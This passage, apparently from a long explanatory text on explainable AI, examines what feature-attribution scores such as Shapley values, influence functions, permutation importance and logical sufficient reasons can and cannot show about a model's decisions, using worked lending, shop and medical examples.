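Part of the first result comes from the test itself, which treats a high score as a sign that raising the variable would help. Shapley values would fail this test even on the lender's exact model. An applicant with an income of −1 gets a Shapley value of −1 for income because their low income has lowered the prediction, yet a higher income would raise it. Dividing the score by the distance from the average would give the correct slope. The distance can't be negative when the baseline is each variable's minimum, which may explain why integrated gradients did better with that baseline than with the average. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that other researchers use the scores in this way, so the experiment is a fair warning about a common practice, but it is weaker evidence that awkward curves are common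 in trained networks.

The theorem also explains why Chen and colleagues could get useful results from the same kind of score. These Shapley values describe the effect of setting a variable to its average, not the effect of changing it slightly from its present value.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly and then querying the model directly. To find out whether an income of 2.5 would help the applicant at (2, 2), the lender can compute f(2.5, 2), which is 0.5. Checking a whole range takes more queries, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that change together. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than its inputs, and an auditor wants to know whether altering ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect such a change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That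 is a lot of queries for one explanation, but it is often feasible for an audit.

### Influence of the training records

A prediction also depends on the model's training records. The direct way to measure one record's influence is to remove it and retrain the model, but this is too slow to repeat for thousands of records. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect of removing a record without retraining.

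Let θ be the model's parameters and L(z, θ) its loss, or error, on a training record z. Training has found the θ that minimises the average loss over n records. If someone gives z a little extra weight ε, the best parameters shift, and the prediction for an applicant x changes at the rate

df(x)/dε = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here the gradients are with respect to the parameters, not the inputs. ∇L(z) shows how the extra weight pushes the parameters, and ∇f(x) shows how the prediction changes with them. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how strongly the other records limit the parameters' movement. Removing the record is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the prediction changes by about −1/n times this rate. The calculation needs both the model's internals and its training data.

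In the lender's data, every record has zero influence because the model fits them all perfectly, so none of them shifts the parameters. Suppose that among 1,000 records, someone mistypes the outcome of the applicant at (1, −1) as 3 instead of 2. The formula implies that this mistake raises the prediction for another applicant at (1, −1) by about 20/1,000, or 0.02. The same mistake in a record at (2, 2) would raise the prediction for another applicant at (2, 2) by only 0.004, because many more records show how the outcome behaves when income and spending rise together. The mistake at (1, −1) does not change the prediction for the applicant at (2, 2).

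Looking for the training records most similar to an applicant would miss such differences. In an example from Koh and Liang, a model distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. One training image of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two images as very different despite their shared label.

The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction and has only one lowest point. These conditions hold for standard linear and logistic regression with a suitable penalty. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images to classify handwritten digits. For the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, the estimates closely matched the changes measured by removing each image and retraining.

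Neural networks break the assumptions because their loss surfaces have many low points and developers usually stop training before reaching one, so H may not have a usable inverse. Koh and Liang replaced the loss near the final parameters with a convex approximation and found that the estimates were still informative for a convolutional network trained on the same digits. A result from a network that small is weak support for using the method on a language model with billions of parameters, where H is far too large to compute exactly and every approximation adds error. Checking the estimates by retraining without one record at a time, as was done for the digits, would also take far too much computation, so an inspector who names the documents behind a language model's answer usually has no direct way to confirm the list.

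## Does an influential variable have to be related to the outcome?

Influence scores describe how a model's output responds to its variables. A variable can have a large influence in a perfectly accurate model and still be unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor if it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another variable. People often overlook this possibility, so a doctor may assume from a symptom's high score that the symptom is related to the disease.

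### Variables that cancel noise

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a very small example. There are two variables, and X1 = Y − X2, where Y is the outcome and X2 is independent of it. To picture this, suppose that Y is a shop's takings for the day, X2 is the cash it pays out to suppliers, and X1 is the cash left in the till. The best model adds the two variables:

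f = x1 + x2 = (y − x2) + x2 = y

A model that adds the payouts to the cash left in the till predicts takings without error, and both weights are 1. Yet someone who knew only the payouts could do no better than guess the average takings. If takings and payouts have the same variance, the cash left in the till accounts for only half of the variance in takings, and including the payouts accounts for the other half.

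Haufe and colleagues' other example involves random noise. The outcome is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One sensor's reading, X1, is the outcome plus noise with variance s1². A second sensor's reading, X2, is only noise, with variance s2², and the two noises have a correlation of c. The best linear model, scaled so that its squared weights add up to 1, has the weights

w1 = α and w2 = −α·c·s1/s2, where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s1/s2)²)

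With s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the sensor that is unrelated to the outcome has about as much weight as the related one. Adding it to the first sensor raises accuracy from 87% to 97%. Multiplying each weight by its variable's standard deviation gives 0.94 and −0.50, so even after rescaling, the unrelated sensor has about half the weight of the related one.

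Haufe and colleagues give a more realistic example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a reading that is high for a 30-year-old may be ordinary for a 70-year-old. A good model subtracts the part of the reading that age accounts for, so it gives age a weight even though older people are no more likely to have the disease.

The lender's variables come close to this. Income and spending each account for only 5% of the variance in the outcome on their own, but their coefficients are 1 and −1. If the outcome were x1 − 0.9·x2 instead, spending would be a pure suppressor, because its covariance with the outcome would be 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 while its coefficient would be −0.9.

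### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a test for attribution methods, the statistical association property. A method has this property if a non-zero score for a variable always means that the variable is statistically related to the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do in the example with two sensors. With the numbers above, some of the results are as follows:

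| Method | Related sensor | Unrelated sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or slope of the partial dependence plot | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Shapley values, independent draws | 0.70·x1 | −0.71·x2 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Rise in squared error when the weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Main Sobol index | Above 0 | 0 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 0.91 | 0 |

The first four methods lack the property, as do LIME, integrated gradients, Shapley values computed with draws conditional on the known variables, and counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to a record that would reverse the decision. Haufe and colleagues add layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition to this list. Both methods pass credit backwards through a network's layers.

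Wilming and colleagues attribute the successful methods' performance to their use of correlations in the data. The shop example shows that using correlations isn't enough. Suppose takings and payouts are both one standard deviation above average on some day, so the cash left is exactly average. Shapley values computed with independent draws give payouts all the credit for the high prediction. If the draws are instead conditioned on the known variables, payouts still get half the credit.

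Haufe and colleagues consider the statistical association property necessary for most purposes people have for explanations, including scientific discovery. This seems too strict. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two fair coins and an outcome that is 1 if they land differently and 0 if they match. Neither coin is related to the outcome by itself, but together they determine it. A method with this property would have to give both coins a score of zero, so it would miss the kind of interaction that a geneticist might use machine learning to find.

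"Related to the outcome" can mean related on its own or related once other variables are known. Payouts alone are unrelated to takings, but combined with the cash left in the till, they reveal the takings exactly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges this conditional relationship but argues that it can be of little practical interest and needs a different interpretation.

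Ewald and colleagues prove that if a variable's conditional permutation importance is not zero, the variable is related to the outcome given all the others. A change in accuracy after dropping the variable and refitting the model supports the same conclusion if both models are the best possible. To find out whether a variable is related to the outcome on its own, an inspector can train a model on that variable alone and compare it with a constant prediction. For payouts, the two would be equally accurate.

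Ordinary permutation importance is the least informative here, because it can be high for a variable that is unrelated to the outcome in both senses. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 records in which x2 was a nearly exact copy of x1 and neither was related to the outcome. A linear model that explained 99.7% of the variance in test data still included the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. The two parts nearly cancelled in every unshuffled record, so the term barely affected the predictions. Shuffling either variable stopped them from cancelling, which made both variables appear relevant.

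### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a model's weights without knowing the correlations or the causal structure of its data. In the shop's model, f = x1 + x2, one of the variables only removes noise. If X1 and X2 were independent and the outcome were their sum, the model would have the same weights, but each variable would supply its own information about the outcome. Simple models have this problem too, since their weights are equally easy to read in both situations.

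In 2014, Haufe and other colleagues had proposed converting the weights of a linear model into a pattern, which shows how each variable varies with the model's output. The pattern is the covariance of each variable with the output:

a = Σ·w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the variables and w is the list of weights. Some versions also divide by the variance of the output, which changes only the scale. If takings and payouts both have a variance of 1, the cash left has a variance of 2 and a covariance of −1 with payouts, so the pattern is

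- cash left: 2·1 + (−1)·1 = 1
- payouts: (−1)·1 + 1·1 = 0

Neuroscientists often use this conversion because sensors on the head pick up a lot of shared noise. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a model trained on brain recordings can have high raw weights at places with no relevant signal, because those weights help cancel noise.

A pattern can't replace the weights, because it measures how each variable covaries with the model's output, not how the model uses that variable. If the lender used only income, f = x1, the weights would be 1 and 0, but the pattern would be 1 and 0.9, because spending rises with income. An auditor who read the pattern as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that it used spending. A pattern is also informative about the outcome only if the model's predictions are good. Because covariance is calculated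 for one variable at a time, both coins would get zero.

The original conversion works only for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to single predictions of non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, converts the weights of a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, in a similar way. In a benchmark where the relevant variables were known, PatternLocal gave fewer high scores to irrelevant variables than the other methods tested.

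### A true report about the model?

A high score for payouts may still describe the shop's model correctly, since the model does respond to them, and be wrong only if someone reads it as describing takings. Janzing and colleagues argued for independent draws on similar grounds.

Their distinction between the entered value and the real quantity also shows the limits of the reply. If a clerk types a payout that is £100 too high, the prediction rises by £100. But if the shop really pays its suppliers another £100, the recorded payout rises by £100 and the till holds £100 less, so the prediction doesn't change. Haufe and colleagues therefore question whether such a model "uses" the variable at all.

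Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, distinguishes four things that an explanation might be about. For payouts, only one of the four answers is yes:

| | Association | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Are payouts related to the prediction? No | Does changing the entered payout change the prediction? Yes |
| The world | Are payouts related to takings? No | Does paying out more change takings? No |

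Gradients and permutation importance answer the question in the top right cell, which is useful to anyone worried about typing errors, faulty sensors or people who lie on a form. They also show that the model depends on a stable relationship between its variables. If the shop began to pay suppliers by bank transfer but still entered the amounts as payouts, every prediction would be too high by the amount entered. A method that gave payouts a score of zero would not reveal this risk.

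But the reply does not apply when someone asks what would happen if their circumstances changed. For that question, *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) separates a variable's direct effect on a model's output from its total effect, which also includes its effect through other variables. Partial dependence plots show direct effects. For payouts, the direct effect is a line with a slope of 1 and the total effect is flat. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes a similar division for single predictions. Both methods require knowledge of how the variables affect one another, which the model doesn't contain.

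### Equally good models

A second reason a model may not reflect the world is that different models can predict the same outcome about equally well while relying on different variables. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Unlike the instability of coefficients between samples, this effect occurs when the data stay the same.

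Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed measuring importance over the whole set of good models. They choose a reference model and a tolerance ε, and define the Rashomon set as all models of a given kind whose expected error is at most ε above the reference model's. For each model, they define its reliance on a variable as

MR(f) = error after shuffling the variable / error before shuffling

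A value of 1 means no reliance. The result is a range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set.

The lender's exact model has an error of zero, so its ratio is undefined. Suppose instead that the outcomes include noise with a variance of 1. The true rule then has an error of 1, and shuffling income raises it to 3, so the rule's reliance on income is 3. Among linear models with an error of at most 1.05, reliance on income ranges from about 1.5 to 5.1, and the coefficient of income from about 0.5 to 1.5. An inspector would therefore describe these models very differently, even though a lender could hardly tell them apart by their accuracy.

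Fisher and colleagues used such ranges to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They could not inspect the program, so they examined many models that predict its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and variables that stand in for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their good models relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

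Other studies confirm that the best single model can be a poor guide to how important a variable is. In *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, race was important in the best model for predicting whether someone would reoffend within two years, but not significantly important across 350 nearly optimal models. Age was the least important variable in the best model but moderately important across the 350 models.

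*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking of variables from the single best decision tree with the ranking from the 10,000 best. The rank correlation was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, but 0.02 and −0.22 on two others. When the 100 best trees were used instead of the single best, the correlations rose to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64, so an inspector can learn a lot from far fewer than 10,000 trees.

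*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) adds the problem of variables that nobody recorded. If an unrecorded variable such as income were held fixed, the true rule would depend only on the recorded variables. The analyst sets an upper limit on the error such a model could have on the whole dataset, then widens the set of good models to include every model within that limit. The resulting range of importance values contains the true importance with high probability, provided that the limit is right and the analyst also allows for differences between groups with different values of the missing variable.

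They applied this to data on 10,459 credit applicants. The strongest variable was a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies, and every nearly optimal model relied on it. The best model was right 71% of the time, but lowering the required accuracy to 68% admitted a model that did not depend on the risk score. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other variables could easily replace it. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can rule out such a replacement from these data, because it doesn't show that a suitable variable exists.

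Agreement among good models is therefore better evidence than the score of a single model, but it doesn't solve the problem of suppressors. In the shop, every nearly perfect model has to add the payouts back, so payouts would matter in all of them.

### From influence to cause

Suppose an inspector finds that raising a variable raises the prediction, and wants to conclude that raising it in the world would raise the outcome. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a condition from Zhao and Hastie (2021): a partial dependence plot estimates the causal effect if the other variables in the model satisfy the back-door criterion. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, this criterion has two parts:

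- None of the other variables is an effect of the variable in question.
- The other variables block every back-door path, meaning every chain of causal links to the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the variable. A common cause of the variable and the outcome creates such a path.

The model must also be close to the true average outcome for each combination of values, and the data must cover the combinations being compared.

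Both of the shop's variables fail the criterion. The cash left in the till is an effect of payouts, so a model that holds it fixed can't show how payouts affect takings. The plot for payouts has a slope of 1, although paying suppliers more doesn't change takings. If the model excluded the cash, the slope would correctly be zero. The cash is also an effect of takings, so it fails the criterion whichever other variables the model includes. Putting extra money in the till would not raise takings.

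Even when the conditions hold, an importance score doesn't show whether an effect is good or bad. Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for a model's reliance on a treatment that people either receive or don't. If a random half of the patients receive it and the outcome has a remaining variance of 1, a treatment that adds 1 to everyone's outcome has a reliance of 1.5. A treatment that adds 1 for half of the patients and subtracts 1 for the others also has a reliance of 1.5 if the model can predict which patients are which, although its average effect is zero.

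*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) points out that observational data alone can neither confirm nor refute the back-door criterion. For example, if the people in the lender's data spend more because they earn more, giving someone one more unit of income also raises their spending by 0.9, and the outcome improves by only 0.1. If the local cost of living drives both income and spending, the same raise doesn't change spending, and the outcome improves by 1. The records, the model and every influence score are identical in the two situations. To tell which one it is in, the lender would need an experiment or reliable knowledge of why people spend what they do.

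## Is an influential variable a reason for the decision?

When an applicant asks why a lender refused them, it matters which kind of reason they want, because an influence score can be good evidence of one kind and irrelevant to another.

### Three kinds of reason

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, take three kinds of reason from the philosophy of action. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is what someone acted on, and an explanatory reason explains why they acted. For example, reducing child obesity counts in favour of a tax on sugary drinks, but legislators might pass the tax because they own shares in bottled water companies.

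Motivating and explanatory reasons are harder to tell apart. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Maria Alvarez, who imagines that John punches Peter after learning that Peter has betrayed him. John's motivating reason is the betrayal, while the explanatory reason is that he knows about it.

A credit model's refusal has explanatory reasons, such as the applicant's income, the model's weights and the lender's cut-off. Influence scores are evidence about these reasons.

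There can also be normative reasons for and against the refusal. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and T. M. Scanlon, hold that normative reasons are facts, and a fact can count in favour of a decision whoever or whatever makes it. If an applicant has just lost their job, that is a reason to refuse the loan even if the model never received that information.

Whether a model can have motivating reasons depends on what such reasons are. On one popular view, they are mental states, such as beliefs, and a credit model presumably has none. Cappelen and Dever instead treat reasons as things with content, which means that reasons are about something. They argue that an AI system's outputs can have content because of external facts, such as the system's history, so a model could in principle have motivating reasons. But they admit that they have shown at most how a system can say that an applicant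 is high-risk, not how to get its reasons for saying so. On either view, the people who chose to use the model have motivating reasons, perhaps that it is cheaper than human assessors, and inspecting the model would not reveal them.

Cappelen and Dever also doubt that studying a network's computations will ever lead to reasons, because people have always explained their decisions without knowing how their brains work. This shows that such knowledge isn't necessary, but it could still be useful, since a person can often say what they acted on, while a credit model returns only a number. A model's internals can be strong evidence of explanatory reasons, as when researchers replaced Texas features with California ones and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

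### Sufficient and necessary reasons

Logicians define the reasons for a decision without referring to mental states. Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has a job and also has a guarantor or collateral:

approve = job AND (guarantor OR collateral)

One applicant has all three, and the lender approves the loan. This decision has two sufficient reasons, or smallest sets of values that fix it whatever the other values are:

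- job and guarantor
- job and collateral

An applicant with a job and a guarantor would get the loan with or without collateral, but a job or a guarantor alone would not be enough. A guarantor and collateral would not be enough either, because the lender would refuse an applicant without a job.

Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, also defines necessary reasons, which are smallest conditions that have to stay true for the decision to be guaranteed. In this case they are

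- having a job
- having a guarantor or collateral

Reversing the approval would require removing the job, or both the guarantor and the collateral. The lists of sufficient and necessary reasons can each be worked out from the other, because every sufficient reason is a minimal set containing at least one item from each necessary reason, meaning that no item can be dropped from it.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) proves that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and that two people who share a sufficient reason must get the same decision. For example, if having a job and a guarantor is a sufficient reason for a lender's approval, the lender will approve everyone who has both. Attribution scores don't provide this guarantee, because they may differ for another applicant with the same job and guarantor.

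When variables have more than two values, reasons can also show how far a value could move. Darwiche gives the example of a decision tree that returns "yes" for people under 18 with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, people from 18 to 39 with a BMI of at least 27, and people of 40 or over with a BMI of at least 25. It returns "yes" for a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28. If a reason can only repeat the patient's own intervals, it is that they are at least 40 and have a BMI between 27 and 30. Darwiche prefers what he calls the general reason, which may use any condition that the patient meets:

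- at least 18 years old with a BMI of at least 27, or
- at least 40 years old with a BMI of at least 25

This shows that the patient would still get a "yes" at the age of 20, or with a BMI of 26.

Necessary reasons also need care, because making one false does not always change the decision. In another of Darwiche's examples, a model diagnoses a disease in a patient called Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. One necessary reason is that she is overweight or has type A blood. The decision would be reversed if she were underweight with type O blood, but not if she were underweight with type AB. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) guarantees only that breaking a necessary reason leads either to a different decision or to the same decision for a different reason. Under Darwiche's general version, breaking the reason in any way changes the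 decision.

Reversing a decision may not be enough if there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a lender can approve a large loan, approve a small one or decline. An applicant approved for a small loan wants a large one, but changes that reverse the decision might get them declined. Darwiche treats "small loan" and "declined" as one outcome and finds the general necessary reasons for that combined outcome. Any change that breaks one of those reasons leads to a large loan.

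### Scores for the same decision

Suppose that half of all applicants have a job, half have a guarantor and half have collateral, independently of one another. The lender then approves an applicant it knows nothing about with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. For an applicant who has all three, revealing only the job raises this to 3/4. Revealing only the guarantor or only the collateral raises it to 1/2, and revealing the job with either one makes approval certain. Averaging each variable's effect over all six orders in which the three can be revealed gives Shapley values of 11/24 for the job and 1/12 each for the guarantor and the collateral.

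These Shapley values correctly put the job first, but they don't show that the guarantor and the collateral can replace each other. A scorecard could start at 1 and deduct 11/12 for having no job, 1/6 for no guarantor and 1/6 for no collateral. The same applicant would score 1, the average score would again be 3/8, and the Shapley values would again be 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. But losing the guarantor always lowers the scorecard's score by 1/6, whereas it doesn't change the decision under the lender's rule if the applicant still has collateral.

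Someone who already knew that the model was a yes-or-no rule with these three variables could work out the rule from the scores, because no other such rule produces them. An applicant who receives only the three numbers could not be expected to do this.

The scores also depend on who else applies. If 90% of applicants have a job, the Shapley value of the job falls to about 0.09, while the guarantor and the collateral get about 0.12 each. The job now ranks last, although it is the only one of the three that was necessary for this applicant. The low score makes sense as a statement about expectations, because learning that someone has a job barely changes the expected decision when nearly everyone has one. The sufficient and necessary reasons stay the same because they don't depend on how common each value is.

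Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, describes another score, called responsibility, which comes from research on causation. It is

1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change first before changing this one would reverse the outcome. Losing the job would reverse the approval immediately, so the job's responsibility is 1. Losing the guarantor would do so only if the collateral had already gone, so its responsibility is 1/2, and the same is true of the collateral. A responsibility of 1/2 reveals that something else could have taken the guarantor's place, but not what.

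### Irrelevant variables with non-zero scores

Logicians call a variable relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant variable can still have a nonzero Shapley value. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found many examples by having a computer search through yes-or-no rules with three or four variables.

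They then showed how to construct such cases for any larger number of variables. One of their rules can be put in terms of lending. Ordinary customers need both a job and a guarantor, while premium customers need only a job. A premium customer with no job and no guarantor applies, and the lender refuses. The only sufficient reason for the refusal is the lack of a job. If each variable is present half of the time, the Shapley values are as follows:

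| | Shapley value | Relevant to the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| No job | −0.417 | Yes |
| No guarantor | −0.042 | No |
| Premium customer | +0.083 | No |

The general construction works the same way. It takes a strict rule and a lenient rule, which approves everyone the strict rule approves and some other people, and adds a variable that decides which rule applies. The added variable is irrelevant for an applicant whom even the lenient rule refuses, but it still gets a positive score because it raises the chance of approval for other people.

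*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses similar constructions to prove that a relevant variable can score zero, and that for any number of variables from four up, an irrelevant one can have the largest score. The proofs show that such rules exist, but not that they are common among trained models. Of the 65,536 possible rules with four yes-or-no variables, only at least about 250 are proven to give an irrelevant variable a non-zero score, and this proven share shrinks as variables are added. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their bounds as loose, and their earlier search had found such problems to be far from uncommon.

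*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a more striking example. A model has two yes-or-no variables, x1 and x2, and returns 1 whenever x1 is present. If x1 is absent, it returns 3/2 when x2 is present and −1/2 when it is not. For a record in which both are present, x1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so changing only x2 has no effect. Yet the Shapley value of x1 is 0 and that of x2 is 1/4. Revealing x1 first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and revealing it second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, so the two contributions cancel.

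### Objections to the refutation

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* discloses that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected it in 2023. One objection is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that if an extremely important variable can score zero, it is hard to see what the score could mean without misleading people.

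The premium customer's +0.083 correctly reflects that premium customers are more likely than others to get a loan. It is misleading only as a reason for this refusal. Huang and Marques-Silva also quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, which said that a variable with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. Mathematically, this is guaranteed only for a variable that never changes the prediction for anyone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states the property in this form, and only for independent draws. Customer status does change the decision for some people, so the example doesn't contradict the property. But many users would assume that the guarantee applied to the decision in front of them, and the counterexamples show that it doesn't.

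Another possible objection is that real models have continuous variables and outputs, unlike these yes-or-no rules. Létoffé and colleagues answer it with a continuous model whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. The variable that alone determines the output scores zero in this model too.

Defenders of SHAP also point to its record, including contributions to papers in leading scientific journals. Létoffé and colleagues respond that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and want the most significant conclusions based on SHAP to be reassessed. Reassessment seems justified where a study treated a score as the reason for a particular prediction. It is much less urgent where researchers used scores to choose what to investigate next and then tested their choices by other means.

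### Repaired scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to what SHAP averages, not to Shapley's method of averaging. The repaired version, which *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) developed, replaces the expected prediction with

v(S) = 1 if the values in S fix the decision, and 0 otherwise

A variable then gets credit for each order in which revealing it settles the decision. In the guarantor example, the job settles it when revealed second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. The guarantor settles it only when the job is revealed first and the guarantor second, which happens in one order, and the same is true of the collateral.

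| Score | Job | Guarantor | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, each present for half of applicants | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Shapley value, 90% of applicants have a job | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Repaired score | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The repaired score is zero exactly when a variable is irrelevant. It also doesn't depend on the numbers that stand for the possible outputs. In the model that returned 1, 3/2 or −1/2, replacing 3/2 with 2 would change the ordinary Shapley value of x1 from 0 to about −0.19, even though x1 would still fix the output at 1 in the same way. The repaired scores would remain 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

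But the repaired scores still don't list the combinations that would have been enough. Suppose an applicant has a job, a guarantor and collateral. Each of the three gets a repaired score of 1/3 whether the lender requires all three, any two or any one. Ordinary Shapley values would distinguish these rules, with scores of 7/24, 1/6 and 1/24 respectively.

Létoffé and colleagues compared how SHAP and their own tool, nuSHAP, rank variables on 11 datasets. They used a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top three variables. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for iris flowers to 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the tools is fair for the larger datasets but too strong for the smallest ones. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, since the two tools are meant to compute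 different things.

For complex models, nuSHAP checks a sample of records instead of every possible input. It treats a set of values as sufficient for the decision if no record in the sample has those values but a different decision. This could be a problem for variables such as exact income. If nobody else in the sample has exactly the applicant's income, nuSHAP counts income alone as sufficient.

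### The cost of finding logical reasons

Finding one sufficient reason takes few steps. The inspector starts with all the applicant's values and tries to drop each in turn, keeping it only if the remaining values would no longer guarantee the decision. In the guarantor example, the inspector keeps the job because dropping it would allow a refusal, then drops the guarantor because the remaining values still guarantee approval. The collateral then has to stay, so the result is "job and collateral". Trying to drop the collateral before the guarantor gives "job and guarantor" instead.

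The hard part is checking whether a set of values fixes the decision, because it must do so for every combination of the others. With 30 free yes-or-no variables there are about a billion combinations. Some kinds of model have a structure that makes the check fast:

| Model | Cost |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | One sufficient reason takes little longer than sorting the variables |
| Decision tree | One sufficient reason, or all the necessary ones, can be found quickly, but finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard |
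| Random forest or boosted trees | Programs that solve logic puzzles can search for reasons, without a guarantee of speed |
| Neural network | Darwiche describes an exact method for networks with yes-or-no inputs and units, which has handled hundreds of inputs |

Deciding whether a variable is relevant means considering every sufficient reason, and there can be exponentially many. Computer scientists believe that, for models in general, this is even harder than NP-complete problems, for which nobody has a method that is always fast. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore predicted that any repaired score would be slow to compute, and so far nobody has found a fast exact method.

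Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) classes them as NP-hard in general. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's approximate ranking of the variables with the exact ranking for 3,200 inputs to small models. The two rankings matched completely for only 113 inputs.

Another drawback of logical reasons is that they must hold whatever the other values are, even for people who could not exist. Suppose that only people with jobs can get a guarantor. Among possible applicants, having a guarantor would then be enough for the decision, so the reason would not need to mention the job. But a lender that left the job out would hide that the model checks it. Choosing whether to count impossible applicants is similar to choosing between independent and conditional draws for Shapley values.

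### What influence can and cannot show

| Question | Can an influence score answer it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rely on this variable? | A high score shows that it does, if the method changes only this variable. A low score may mean that others can stand in for it | Changing several variables together |
| Would a slightly higher value raise the prediction? | A slope can show this, but a Shapley value can't | Querying the model |
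| Which variables should an inspector test first? | Yes | |
| How far could the value move before the decision changed? | No | General reasons, or more queries |
| Could something else have taken its place? | No | Sufficient reasons |
| Does it justify the decision? | No | Facts about the world, and a view of what should count |
| Why did the model learn to use it? | No | The history of the training data |
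| Does it stand in for another variable? | No | Data that include the other variable |

An example in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows that even the sign of a Shapley value can depend on who else is in the population, with the person and the model unchanged. The model is g = x1 − x2², and a person has x2 = 4. Raising x2 slightly lowers this person's prediction, with a slope of −8, whatever the population. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its average square is 13, so the Shapley value of x2 is 13 − 16 = −3. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average square is 28 and the Shapley value is +12.

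An attribution also doesn't depend on the lender's approval threshold. In the running example, an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of −1 has a prediction of 2, with a Shapley value of 1 for each variable. If the lender approves predictions above 1.9, a small fall in this applicant's income would lead to a refusal. If it approves predictions above 0, their income could fall to the average and they would still be approved.

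Logical reasons can locate such thresholds, but they don't justify a decision either. Darwiche shows an image that a neural network correctly classified as the digit 0. One sufficient reason consists of three white pixels out of 256, so the network would classify as a 0 any image in which those three pixels are white. The three pixels completely explain the output, but they are a poor reason to believe that the image shows a zero.

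Reasons of this kind also don't explain why a model learned its rule. Cappelen and Dever describe an imaginary credit model called SmartCredit, which learned to reproduce the ratings human assessors had given millions of past customers. If SmartCredit lowers people's ratings for following fans of French film on Twitter, the cause might be a real link with missed payments or a prejudice among the assessors. Inspecting the model would reveal the pattern, but finding its source would require checking which past customers actually paid.

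### Proxies

A proxy is a variable that carries information about another variable the model doesn't receive. The surnames and birthplaces in the London medical school's screening program were proxies for sex and ethnicity.

Suppose a lender's applicants belong to two equally large groups, A and B. In group A, 80% of applicants live in a certain district, compared with 20% in group B. The lender's model approves everyone who lives in the district and refuses everyone else, so it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B without using group membership.

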